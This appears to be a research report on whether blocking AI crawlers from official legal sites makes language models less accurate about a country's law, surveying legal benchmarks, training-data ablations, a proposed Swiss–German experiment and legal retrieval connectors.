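A model can also repeat a repealed rule because the rule appears often in its training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted a fact they had learned. Larger models, and models asked about more frequently mentioned subjects, tended to give the memorised answer, though model families differed widely. If hundreds of old pages give the two-month cap, a model may still give that figure even when the user supplies the amendment.

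### Whether law is more like news or medicine

Many sites copy national statutes, as they do news, and explain the important ones in their own words. Leaving out blocked official sites therefore probably makes almost no difference to what models learn about well-known statutes, except for recent amendments that other sites have not yet covered.

Ordinary judgments on one closed site are more like specialised medical publishing, where losing the blocked pages seemed to matter. The judgments may be even harder to replace. A medical fact is true everywhere, so a model can learn it from a foreign hospital's page when another page is blocked, but it cannot learn Australian law from a Canadian judgment.

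The comparison with medicine is limited because the medical gap may reflect how much text was missing more than how unique that text was. The blocked medical sites included research publishers such as BioMed Central, but also WebMD and Healthline, and many other sites repeat the basic health facts that WebMD gives.

Models can also learn a legal rule without seeing every judgment that applies it. Most tenancy decisions apply settled rules to new facts, so a model could miss thousands of them and still give the correct deposit cap. The loss matters when a judgment settles a disputed point and hardly anyone writes about it. Important judgments from high courts usually attract commentary, but tribunal decisions and local regulations often don't, so the largest gaps are likely to be there.

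Fan and colleagues' results cannot confirm any of this. FineWeb-Edu is in English, and its educational filter may have discarded most statutes and judgments before the comparison, so both models may have been trained on very little law. Adding the best-known legal benchmarks would not have solved the problem. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) notes that LegalBench has no task that tests legal knowledge and that LawBench covers only Chinese law.

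### Results from models that respect opt-outs

The developers of Apertus applied the same kind of filter to the training data for full-size models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They checked the robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English sites that supply the most text. According to *Apertus*, this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. *Apertus* does not report whether legal sites show the same gap between languages. If the developers could not obtain a site's file, they kept its pages. A small country's gazette that ranks below the first million would presumably stay in the data too, even if it bars crawlers.

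*Apertus 1.5* reports that, even with the filter, the 8-billion-parameter model leads fully open models of its class on knowledge and on tests about different cultures. But the developers did not train an otherwise identical model with the blocked pages included, so nobody knows how much higher the scores would have been without the filter. Comparisons with other companies' models can't isolate the filter's effect, because those models also differ in size, budget and training method.

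Kandpal and colleagues applied a stricter rule than leaving out blocked sites and trained two 7-billion-parameter models only on the Common Pile, a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. In a comparison of otherwise identical models, those trained on the Common Pile did better than those trained on earlier openly licensed corpora. But the Common Pile's case law is entirely American, so a model trained on it can do well on general tests after reading almost no judgments from other countries. Good average scores therefore don't show that such a model knows those countries' law.

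*Apertus 1.5* offers some evidence that adding legal text to training improves a model's scores on legal tests. Its developers tested each new dataset by substituting it for 30% of the text in the last fifth of a small model's training. They accepted a legal dataset only if it raised legal scores without noticeably lowering general ones. Two collections passed and made up 1.7% of the text in the first two stages of training. One was MultiLegalPile, presumably without the parts whose licences forbid commercial use. In the third stage, the developers replaced both with Swiss case law, which made up 2.7% of the text, or about 6 billion tokens for the smaller Apertus model. These tests don't show how much of this legal text blocking crawlers would have removed.

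### Experiments with legal text

The closest existing experiment removed American legal text from The Pile. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) divided the corpus into nine categories and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, leaving out a different category each time. The legal category, which contained US court opinions and patent texts, made up 9% of the corpus. Removing it lowered the average score on 27 question sets by 0.6 points. None of those sets covers law, so the experiment measured what court opinions and patents contribute to general knowledge.

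In the same study, leaving out PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8 points. Leaving out academic papers in fields such as physics and philosophy did not lower scores on academic questions, but leaving out Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9 points. The study attributes this to general web text already covering many academic subjects. The effect of blocking a legal collection probably also depends on how much of its content appears elsewhere on the web.

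The same study measured the effect of outdated training text. The team trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, tweets and scientific articles from different years. Each year between the training text and the test lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by about 0.4 points on average. Further training on examples from the same year as the test did not remove the effect. None of the tasks covered the current version of a rule, where a single amendment can make a correct answer wrong.

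Other researchers have added legal text instead of removing it. *LexSumm and LexT5* (2024) describes further training of a general model, T5, on LexFiles, the English-language legal corpus mentioned earlier. LexFiles holds over 19 billion tokens, according to *Exploring the Nexus of Large Language Models and Legal Systems* (2024). The new model beat T5 on all eight tasks of a legal knowledge test, which asks a model to fill in missing words, such as the number of an article in a human rights judgment. But the test passages came from a held-out part of LexFiles, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the style of these documents. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) describes models trained on 8.3 million US court opinions, so it can't show the effect on what models learn about other countries' law.

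No published experiment appears to have removed one country's law from a corpus and then tested what the model knew about it.

### A test that could settle the question

Switzerland would be a good country to start with, because it has both federal law, which many sites probably copy, and the law of 26 cantons, which fewer sites have reason to copy. Germany could serve as the comparison, since the two countries share a language. Researchers would train otherwise identical models on four corpora:

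| Corpus | Swiss official sites and legal databases | Word-for-word copies elsewhere | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Sites removed | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Copies removed too | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Control | Kept | Kept | Kept, but with an equal amount of random non-legal text removed |

Other web text would replace the omitted text, so that every model trains on the same number of tokens. German law would stay the same throughout. The control would show how much scores change when the omitted text is unrelated to law.

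Most of the material for a second run already exists. Fan and colleagues have published labels marking which documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2 come from sites that restrict AI crawlers, along with lists of more than 487,000 English and 333,000 multilingual domains. A second run could use these to remove only the Swiss sites that block crawlers. *Swiss Legislation (article-level)* describes a dataset that contains 401,313 articles of federal law and 349,704 of cantonal law, and records the source of each cantonal text. The dataset is private, so researchers would need its owner's permission or have to rebuild it from the official portals. The Swiss case law used for Apertus 1.5 is public, with about 974,000 entries listed on Hugging Face, which hosts it. For Germany, Open Legal Data's *May 2026 Dataset Available* (2026) describes a release of 423,941 decisions and 113,537 laws, with 7.4 million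 citation links that would let researchers separate leading cases from obscure ones.

The models should come in at least two sizes, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be too small to learn rare rules. Repeating each run with the text in a different order would show how much scores vary by chance. To use less compute, the experiment could follow Fan and colleagues' second method and change only the final stage of training. The unfinished versions of Apertus 1.0 would suit this, since its developers released them and had not yet added any legal collections to the training data.

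Swiss and German lawyers would write about 2,000 questions for each kind of law: federal statutes, cantonal or state rules, and judgments. The questions should not repeat the source's wording. For rules that have changed, one wrong option should be the repealed version, to show whether a model has learned the outdated rule or neither version. A strong model given the source text should answer nearly every question correctly, just as one model correctly answered 99.0% of Fan and colleagues' newspaper questions. Researchers should also count how many pages in the corpus state each rule.

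The result is the drop in scores on Swiss questions after removing the Swiss sites, minus the drop on German questions:

effect = (Swiss score, full − Swiss score, removed) − (German score, full − German score, removed)

Suppose the Swiss score falls from 60% to 53% and the German score from 61% to 60%. The effect of removing the Swiss sites is 7 − 1 = 6 percentage points. Researchers could then remove the German sites and keep the Swiss ones to check whether the result depends on the choice of country.

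If blocking official sources makes models worse at a country's law, a model trained without those sources should score clearly lower than one trained on the full corpus, and the gap should be largest for rules with few copies elsewhere. The claim would fail for these two countries if the gap were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, even for judgments that no other site republishes. To draw that conclusion, the model trained on the full corpus must score well above guessing, because otherwise removing sources could not lower its score much. The estimate must also be precise. With 2,000 questions and scores near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the test could miss an effect of one or two points.

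The other corpora would help explain the result. If scores fall only when republished copies are also removed, those copies protect models from the effects of a block. If scores hold up even then, models can learn enough from commentary, and a gazette's crawler rules have little effect on what they learn.

For a country such as Australia, researchers would first have to obtain the judgments from the courts or under a licence and add them to the full corpus. Otherwise, as in the original experiment, they would be comparing two models that were both trained without the judgments.

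## How accuracy on legal questions differs between countries

Several teams have asked trained models legal questions about different countries, in most cases without letting them look anything up. The models have usually done better on American and EU law than on Australian or Saudi law. The tests don't show why, and none of the teams checked whether the countries' legal sites allow crawlers. Nobody has compared models trained with and without one country's law.

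### Early tests on American judgments

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues were the first to test systematically how often chatbots get case law wrong. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts (the Supreme Court, the regional courts of appeals and the district courts) and put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

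The fourteen tasks ranged from naming the court that decided a case to stating its central holding, the legal principle it stands for. For nine tasks, the researchers checked the answers against existing records. For the other five, they asked each question twice, with settings that let the answer vary, and counted contradictory answers as an error. This method gives only a minimum error rate, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

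On the nine tasks with checkable answers, the error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. When asked whether one case agreed with another, the models were about as accurate as guessing. Their answers about central holdings were contradictory at least 63% of the time.

The models were most accurate on Supreme Court cases and least accurate on district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the four models made far fewer errors on roughly the most prominent tenth, and errors were most common on the oldest and newest cases. Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and well on the Second, which includes New York. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, although lawyers generally consider it the most influential of these courts.

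Blocking crawlers is unlikely to explain these regional differences, because open collections offer federal opinions in bulk regardless of which court wrote them. A more likely cause is how often other documents discuss a case. That would explain the results for prominent cases but not those for the D.C. Circuit.

The error rates are out of date, since the newest of the four models is from late 2023. None of the later studies below repeats the fourteen tasks, so the current rates are unknown. Models may well still make fewer errors on famous cases, because Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern for scholarly references in 2026.

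### One hundred problems in three cities

Countries divide their law up differently, so a model's knowledge of two countries' statutes is hard to compare directly. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, therefore started from practical problems. They rewrote 100 posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit in a few sentences each, without local terms. In one, a tenant has been waiting 45 days for a landlord to return a deposit.

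The researchers put each problem to three models from late 2024, setting it in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Each model had to answer, cite a provision and summarise it. The researchers asked each question ten times and kept the most common response. Two lawyers looked up the cited provision and compared it with the summary. They counted a slightly wrong subsection as a minor error and a summary that did not match the provision as a major one.

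The table gives the share of responses with any error, followed by the share with a major error.

| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% / 13% | 58% / 40% | 55% / 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% / 25% | 57% / 36% | 65% / 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% / 34% | 49% / 36% | 63% / 54% |
| All three | 45% / 24% | 55% / 37% | 61% / 46% |

GPT-4o made about three times as many major errors on legal questions about London and Sydney as on those about Los Angeles. The order of London and Sydney is less certain, because GPT-4o did slightly better on Sydney and the overall gap of six points between the two cities has a standard error of about four, treating the 300 responses for each city as independent.

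Error rates also depended heavily on the subject. On employment, Sydney's error rate (41%) was about the same as that of Los Angeles (43%) and lower than London's (48%). On housing, Sydney's was 79%, compared with 55% for Los Angeles and 61% for London. Australian employment law is largely federal, while each state has its own tenancy law. There were errors in 39% of the responses that cited the federal Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales.

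These models are now two years old, and later ones probably make fewer errors. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with current models, so it is unknown whether the gap between the cities has narrowed.

### Chinese, Californian and German law

Newer models score close to 100% on some comparisons between countries. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions on 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, and the effect on the contract depends on the jurisdiction. The simplest task names one jurisdiction, while the hardest requires the model to match each jurisdiction with the right conclusion from a pool.

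| Model | China named | California named | Germany named | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.1% | 85.7% | 72.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 97.4% | 96.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8% | 89.6% | 57.1% | 12.1% |

The near-perfect scores partly reflect how the team chose the questions. It kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer and cited suitable sources. This filter probably removed many questions about obscure rules, which a missing source would affect most. The scores show that the best models of mid-2026 can answer questions on well-covered points in all three jurisdictions, but not that they know the three bodies of law equally well.

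Several of the weaker models still had large gaps between countries. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 38 points lower on German law than on Chinese law. Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta, scored about the same on all three countries' laws. A developer's choice of training data may therefore affect the gap as much as a country's publishing rules do. Another Alibaba model generated the questions, which may also have favoured Alibaba's models.

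The low scores on the matching task are harder to interpret. Judging by its scores for each jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 got all three wrong in most of its failures. If it had only swapped two countries' rules, it would still have got the third right, so it may have had trouble with the task's format. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better with the same format.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models often answer legal questions correctly without being able to support their answers. On questions about a single jurisdiction, the first three models in the table scored between 46% and 61% on a citation measure that penalises both wrong and missing sources. However, questions were kept only if three similar models cited suitable sources for them, so stricter scoring may account for some of the shortfall.

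### European and Saudi data protection law

The largest accuracy gap between jurisdictions comes from a test of whether models cite the correct article of a law. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) compares models' answers about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The test has 60 questions on each law, in both Arabic and English. Some ask which article governs a matter, such as transfers of data abroad. Others have no correct article, and every prompt allowed the model to answer that none applied.

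Alrajeh tested three free or open models in July 2026. They named the governing article correctly 94–100% of the time for the GDPR. For the Saudi law, GPT-OSS-120B was right 7% of the time, Nemotron-3-Super 13% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 40%. Usage limits on the free services stopped the test after 372 of 720 planned answers, only 55 of them from Gemini. The gap between the two laws is so large that the missing answers hardly affect the main result, though Gemini's exact score is uncertain.

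The language of the question made little difference. The models cited the GDPR accurately in Arabic and usually got the Saudi law wrong in English, so poor Arabic can't explain the gap. Alrajeh attributes it to how much text about each law the training data contains. That seems likely, since the GDPR is older, the EU publishes it in 24 languages, and companies around the world write about it. But the study did not examine any training data or check whether Saudi sites block crawlers.

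Asking for article numbers is also a narrow test of legal knowledge. Lawyers everywhere refer to parts of the GDPR by number, which makes the numbers easy to learn. A model could know that Saudi law restricts data transfers without knowing which article contains the restriction. On answerable Saudi questions, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one.

A few questions tested whether the models knew the current law. Saudi Arabia has repealed Article 32 of its law, but two of four answers still described what the article requires. Other questions asked which article sets a deadline that is actually in the implementing regulations, and the models named an article in six of nine answers. These numbers are small, but the errors are what one would expect from a model that has read about a law but not its current text.

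The models gave their invented citations an average confidence of 0.91 out of 1, so users would have had little warning. Repeating the question seems to be a better check than the confidence score. Curran and colleagues found that the more often a model gave the same response across ten attempts, the less likely that response was to contain an error.

The three free models in Alrajeh's study are weaker than the best paid models. The study shows that large gaps between jurisdictions remained in free models in 2026, but it doesn't show that the strongest models also have them.

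### Tests of one country's law

*UK – The LinksAI English law benchmark*, from the law firm Linklaters, has 50 questions that would normally need a specialist lawyer with two years' experience. Senior lawyers mark each answer out of 10, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. In October 2023, the best model, Google's Bard, scored 4.4. In the next round, Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0 and OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4.

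In April 2025, the Australian firm Allens (2025) used the same marking scheme to test chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on 30 questions about Australian law, asking each question three times. The average mark for substance was 4.3 out of 5, up from 1.92 a year earlier on the same questions. Citations were weaker. The best model averaged about 1.6 out of 3 for citations, and 23% of all answers either cited no case or statute or invented one.

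The English and Australian marks do not show which country's law the models know better, because the firms asked different questions, Allens marked against the standard of a lawyer with five years' experience, and some of the chatbots could search the web. Reusing the same questions is also a problem because both firms publish material from their tests. Allens acknowledges that sample answers from 2024 may be in later training data, though it found no word-for-word copying.

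Other national benchmarks are even harder to compare. *LEXam* (2025) covers Swiss law with questions from 340 university exams and reference answers by law professors. *Multi-Legal-Bench* lists legal benchmarks in Portuguese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Japanese. Each benchmark has its own tasks, so a higher score on one does not mean that a model answers questions about that country's law more accurately.

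Many benchmarks also give the model the text it needs, so they test reading more than knowledge. In Vals AI's *CaseLaw*, models answer questions about Canadian judgments supplied with the test. Grok 4.3 had the best score in May 2026, at 79.3%, but this is weak evidence of how much Canadian law it had learned. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had stopped improving.

Even when models are given the documents, their scores can differ between countries because of how courts format their decisions. *Multi-Legal-Bench* gave models the same tasks on decisions from five European countries. One was to identify the type of document, such as a judgment or an opinion. Dutch documents often state their type near the top, and a simple keyword search got 96% of them right. When the researchers hid those words, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%.

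### Answers based on foreign law

A model that has not learned a country's rule may answer with another country's rule. Linklaters' *Australia – Allens AI Australian Law Benchmark* (2024) describes an early example. Allens asked Claude 2 whether intellectual property rights could stop someone from reusing a price index under Australian law. Claude 2 cited *Navitaire Inc v Jetstar Airways*, a case that does not exist. It had apparently taken a well-known English case, *Navitaire v EasyJet*, and replaced the British budget airline with an Australian one.

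Chatbots still drew on foreign law in 2025, although every prompt told them to apply Australian law. Nearly every response to a question about the scope of a gene-editing patent mentioned the doctrine of equivalents, which can extend a patent to close variants of the invention. According to Allens, the doctrine is part of patent law in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, but not in Australia. On a contract question set in New South Wales, Gemini 2.0 relied mostly on a Canadian wiki and cited only one primary source, an English case from 1962.

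The examples Allens reports show that the foreign law models apply isn't always American, but they don't measure how often models apply foreign law. Canadian and English sources are plausible substitutes because the three legal systems share much of their history and vocabulary, which also makes the mistake hard for a non-lawyer to spot.

If the user names no country, the model has to assume one, ask, or answer in general terms. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression". A researcher read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country each assumed.

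Without further instructions, the models assumed American rules in about 24% of their responses to English prompts. Most of the other responses compared several countries or stayed general. When told to give only one answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed the same tendency, whether their developers were American or Chinese.

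The 74.5% figure therefore describes how models answer when pushed to commit to one answer, not how they ordinarily behave. A milder instruction, to answer directly and concisely, left the American share at about 25%. The prompts were also bare phrases, whereas real users often mention a city, a currency or an agency that reveals their country. When they don't, their language often won't identify it, since a Nigerian tenant and an Australian employer may both write in English.

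*Location Not Found* (2026), a study not limited to law, reports that models gave the correct local answer but added unnecessary American norms in 17.5% of responses. In 6.5%, American norms replaced the local facts. The second error is more serious, but an irrelevant American rule can also mislead someone who doesn't know which rule applies.

*WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking questions, marks an answer down if it treats American agencies or laws as the norm when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless the answer clearly says that the information is American. This exception seems sensible, because the user can then see that the answer may not apply to them.

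Models also make errors that don't come from foreign law. In the 15 answers in Alrajeh's test where a GDPR article number would have been the obvious mistake, the models instead gave wrong article numbers from the Saudi law. A missing text can therefore lead models to invent local law as well as borrow foreign law, and a test that looks only for American rules would miss the inventions.

### English-speaking countries as a natural comparison

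The United States, England and Australia share a language and a common-law tradition but differ in how freely crawlers can copy their judgments. American judgments are available in bulk, computational analysis of English ones requires a licence, and AustLII bars crawlers from its Australian case law. Errors in the three-city test rose in the same order, from 45% for the United States to 55% for England and 61% for Australia. This looks like evidence that restricted access makes models less accurate.

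The test is weak evidence of how blocking crawlers affects accuracy, because it was almost entirely about legislation. Statutes, codes and regulations made up 88.5% of the laws the models cited, and judgments only 1.4%. AustLII's ban on crawlers does not cover legislation, and open corpora such as KL3M include UK legislation. The restrictions on judgments could have affected these answers only indirectly, for example by keeping judgments that quote and explain statutes out of the training data.

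The results within Australia also suggest that how widely people discuss a law matters more than whether AustLII lets crawlers copy it. The Fair Work Act and the Residential Tenancies Act are both legislation, so AustLII's rules treat them alike, but the error rates on questions about them differed by about 60 points, compared with 16 points between Los Angeles and Sydney. The Fair Work Act covers employers and workers throughout Australia, while the tenancy act covers one state of about 8 million people. The comparison is rough because the questions about the two acts also differed.

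California groups its laws into fewer, larger codes, which makes it easier for models to name the right law, though not necessarily the right section. The models named 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. For most family questions in Los Angeles they cited the California Family Code, whereas for London they cited several acts.

The problems may also have favoured Los Angeles. They seem to come largely from posts by Americans, since the researchers had to remove terms such as "DMV", the agency that issues driving licences in many US states. Even without those terms, the posts describe disputes that arise under American rules. Posts by Australian tenants might have prompted the models to use Australian provisions they had learned better.

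None of the studies described here tests unaided answers about Canada or New Zealand. Both would be useful additions, because CanLII restricts bulk copying and NZLII bans AI use. Results for New Zealand would be hard to interpret, though. The country is much smaller than Australia and its ban dates only from 2025, so models might do badly on its law for reasons unrelated to the ban.

### Why the scores cannot show the effect of blocking

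A model's release date can affect its score more than the country whose law is being tested. In the Australian test, the average mark for substance more than doubled in a year, even though the questions stayed the same. Comparing a 2024 score for one country with a 2026 score for another would therefore mostly measure progress in AI. Tests avoid this problem only if they use the same models and comparable questions, as *Place Matters* and *CrossLex* do.

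Those tests and Alrajeh's study cover only California, England, New South Wales, China, Germany, the EU and Saudi Arabia. None includes a country in Africa, South Asia or Latin America, where the gaps could be larger. Curran and colleagues expect higher error rates in smaller jurisdictions and in languages with less text online, but they tested only large English-speaking cities.

None of the studies described here compared models' accuracy on each country's law with how open that country's legal sites are. The claim that blocked sites make models worse at a country's law is therefore an inference from evidence that models learn rare facts poorly and that some countries' judgments are hard to crawl. The differences in accuracy are consistent with this claim, but they are equally consistent with explanations based on population, commentary or the way countries organise their statutes.

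Researchers could get better evidence by slightly extending the three-city test to ask the same models about both statutes and judgments in Los Angeles and Sydney. AustLII's block covers only judgments, so if it lowers accuracy, Sydney should fall further behind Los Angeles on judgments than on statutes. If Sydney's error rate were 10 percentage points higher on statutes and 25 points higher on judgments, the extra 15 points would be a rough estimate of the block's effect.

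Researchers comparing models' accuracy on Australian and American judgments would have to match the judgments by how often other documents cite them. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy might only reflect how much people write about each country's cases. The researchers would also need to check which Australian judgments are openly available on the courts' own websites. If models did just as badly on those as on judgments that only AustLII publishes, AustLII's block on AI crawlers would be an unlikely cause of the lower accuracy on Australian cases.

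## Whether bulk data and live retrieval fill the gap

The tests in the previous section mostly measured what models know unaided. In everyday use, an assistant can often search the web or query a legal database before it answers, and a developer can download a country's law in bulk before training. Both routes bypass blocks on crawlers, but they are most developed for American law, where they are least needed because open corpora already hold so much of it.

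### Official files and interfaces

A programming interface sends data directly to other programs, so they don't have to load web pages. eCFR and the Federal Register, the two US federal sites that block scrapers, both offer one that requires no key. eCFR's interface includes earlier versions of the regulations, so a program can look up what a rule said on a particular date. The Federal Register's covers documents published since 1994, but each search returns only the first 2,000 results, so developers have to split larger searches by date. The Government Publishing Office (GPO), which supplies the files behind both sites, goes further by providing sitemaps for crawlers on its own site, GovInfo.

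England's Find Case Law service supplies judgments as structured files that label the court, date, parties and judges. According to the National Archives' *Public API*, a feed lists new and revised judgments, each with a code that changes whenever the wording does. The operator of a search tool can therefore replace its copy of a judgment soon after a court corrects it. "Programmatic searching in bulk" requires a separate licence, and it is unclear whether a chatbot that runs one search for each of a million users would need one.

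Bulk files fill a gap in training data only if a developer collects them, and a model trained on them still goes out of date. They are probably more useful to tools that look up the law than to models that memorise it.

### CourtListener's collection and connectors

Free Law Project, the American non-profit behind CourtListener, runs about 200 programs that check court websites for new judgments and download them. The programs get the text quickly but not the official citation, which usually depends on the volume and page of a printed book. Only about 20 states give judgments a citation that doesn't depend on print.

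The project is therefore scanning the books. Palin (2026), in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*, says it is starting where Harvard's scans end, which he puts at 2018. It had scanned over 200,000 pages by April 2026 and aimed for 2.5 million by the autumn. Its software removes the publishers' editorial additions before release. This precaution looks wiser now that the Third Circuit has upheld Westlaw's copyright in its headnotes. Scanning can also get around a court's block on scrapers, but it is slow and covers only judgments that appear in print.

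In May 2026, Free Law Project released a connector that lets AI assistants query CourtListener directly. O'Diah (2026), in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect*, says the connector covers millions of federal and state decisions, as well as court filings and the links between cases that cite each other. It can also check whether citations in a document are real. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The assistant reads a list of the database's functions, chooses one and fills in the details, such as a case name. The connector turns these into a query and returns the result.

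The connector first launched in Claude. Free Law Project's *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants* explains how to add it to ChatGPT, where users must first turn on developer mode. In August it also became available in Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal, a product for law firms and companies (Whiston, 2026, *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise*). Occasional use is free but requires a CourtListener account, and heavier use requires membership. A tenant who asks ChatGPT a question without setting up the connector gets an answer that doesn't draw on it.

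The connector can list later cases that cite a judgment, but it doesn't yet have a tool to check whether the judgment is still good law. Free Law Project is building one. Until that tool is ready, an assistant could quote a judgment accurately but miss that a higher court has overruled it.

Paying customers have another way to retrieve legal material through a model. LawNext's *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters connected its legal research product to Claude.

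### Government interfaces built for AI

GPO has built its own connector. It announced the plan at a December 2025 meeting on congressional data, according to *Congressional Data Task Force Recap*. GPO opened a public preview in January 2026. GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* describes the connector as the first officially supported way for AI systems to query GovInfo. The connector gives access to the same documents as the website but so far offers only basic search and retrieval. GPO presents it as a way to give models newer information than their training data contains.

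No published test measures how much GPO's connector improves legal answers. The closest evidence comes from *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a pilot study published in May 2026. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, a team of government technologists, asked ChatGPT and Gemini for specific US health and spending statistics. The assistants got 2.1% of the health figures right and none of the spending figures. When the team gave them simulated database responses, the assistants picked out the right figure almost every time. Their problem was finding the data, partly because many federal sites load their content with JavaScript, which simple scrapers don't run.

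The team then built connectors for both datasets and tested them in Claude, which answered 95% of the questions correctly. A legal connector would probably do worse, because a spending question has one right figure in one table, while a legal question may depend on an exception in another act.

In the pilot, the team also noticed that a model with a connector was more likely to attempt an answer even when the connector didn't have the right data. The model declined to answer in 3.4% of trials, compared with 22% for ChatGPT and 80% for Gemini in earlier trials without a connector. Switching models may explain part of this drop.

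Connectors, like copies, can be unofficial. Mendoza and colleagues found several such connectors for US census data and one for the spending data, all built without the agencies' involvement. An assistant that uses one may receive official figures without the context needed to read them correctly.

### One question from search to answer

Suppose the ministry has lowered the deposit cap from two months' rent to one, and a model's training data contains only the old rule. A tenant asks an assistant, "My landlord wants two months' deposit. Is that allowed?"

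1. **Recognise the jurisdiction.** The tenant names no country, so the assistant has to ask or work it out from other clues. If it guesses wrong, it may find an accurate, current text of the wrong country's law.

2. **Decide to search.** A model that confidently remembers a two-month cap may answer without looking anything up. If it does search, it will find the regulation more easily if it knows what the regulation is called.

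3. **Find the official page.** The page has to be in the search engine's index. If the ministry bars search crawlers, its page may not appear, even if the site would let a retrieval agent open it. This matters for Australian and English judgments, because AustLII and Find Case Law both keep them out of search engines.

4. **Open the page.** The site may return the regulation, an error or a CAPTCHA, or its robots.txt may tell the agent to stay away. *L-MARS* shows what can happen after a refusal. In this legal research system, *L-MARS* (2025), the software deletes results that contain an error such as 403 or the message "JavaScript is disabled" before a model assesses the evidence. The model then has no sign that an official page was ever among the results.

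5. **Choose a substitute.** The remaining results might include a law firm's article, a republisher's copy and the landlords' association's old PDF. In *L-MARS*, a model judges whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, writes a new query aimed at primary law. Other assistants may simply use whatever is left.

6. **Read and answer.** If the assistant opens the old PDF, the text agrees with what the model remembers. It tells the tenant that two months is allowed and cites a real document. Neither the model nor the tenant has any obvious reason to doubt it.

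Lawyers rely on unofficial copies too. Large American law firms supplied reference answers for a 2025 test by Vals AI, described below, and several of those answers link to copies of the law on Justia, FindLaw and Cornell University's website. One answer, on the law as of March 2025, links to a section of the Maryland code in Justia's 2005 edition. If the section has changed since then, anyone who follows the link will read outdated law.

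A connector to an official database can replace steps 3 to 5 with a single query, which is its main advantage over web search. It does not help with steps 1 and 2.

Nobody appears to have measured how often an assistant uses an unofficial copy when an official site blocks its request for a page. Researchers could test this by setting up an official-looking site with a current rule and a second site with an outdated one, then asking an assistant the same questions once with the first site open and once with it blocked.

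### Which sources AI answers cite

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of cited sources, covers law among many other subjects. It analysed 761,495 citations that ten models with web search gave when answering 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Only 17.5% of the citations went to official institutions, compared with 29.2% to blogs and social media and 21.1% to companies. The official category includes universities and some non-profits, so the share for government sites must be lower.

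The share of official sources ranged from 11.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.8% for GPT-5. Models from the same company cited similar kinds of sources, and company explained 96% of the variation in how suitable the sources were. Whether an assistant finds the gazette may therefore depend more on the company's search system than on how capable the model is.

For pages about medicine, law and finance together, Seo and colleagues rated 38.3% of citations as coming from an unsuitable type of source, compared with 21.1% for other subjects. They give no separate result for law. Their scheme treats official and academic sources as suitable for law, and company pages, blogs and forums as unsuitable. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't take the text itself into account. It would rate a law firm's exact copy of the current regulation as unsuitable and a repealed version on a government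 site as suitable.

Models that cited official sources also didn't always use them accurately. In 42.3% of GPT-5's citations, the cited page did not properly support the sentence, compared with 13.1% for Claude Sonnet. That comparison may be unfair to GPT-5 because the researchers kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, so a correct statement about the last part of a long statute could look invented.

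The study's crawler, which obeyed robots.txt, could not retrieve 33.3% of the addresses of government bodies and other organisations, a rough guide to how often programs fail to open official pages. Not all of these failures were blocks, since across all types of site about a quarter of failures came from PDFs and office files, which some assistants can read.

*Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that government and institutional sites made up roughly 7–9% of sources in ChatGPT's search, Google's AI summaries and ordinary Google results, so the low share isn't unique to AI. The queries included sport and entertainment, where official sources are rarely useful.

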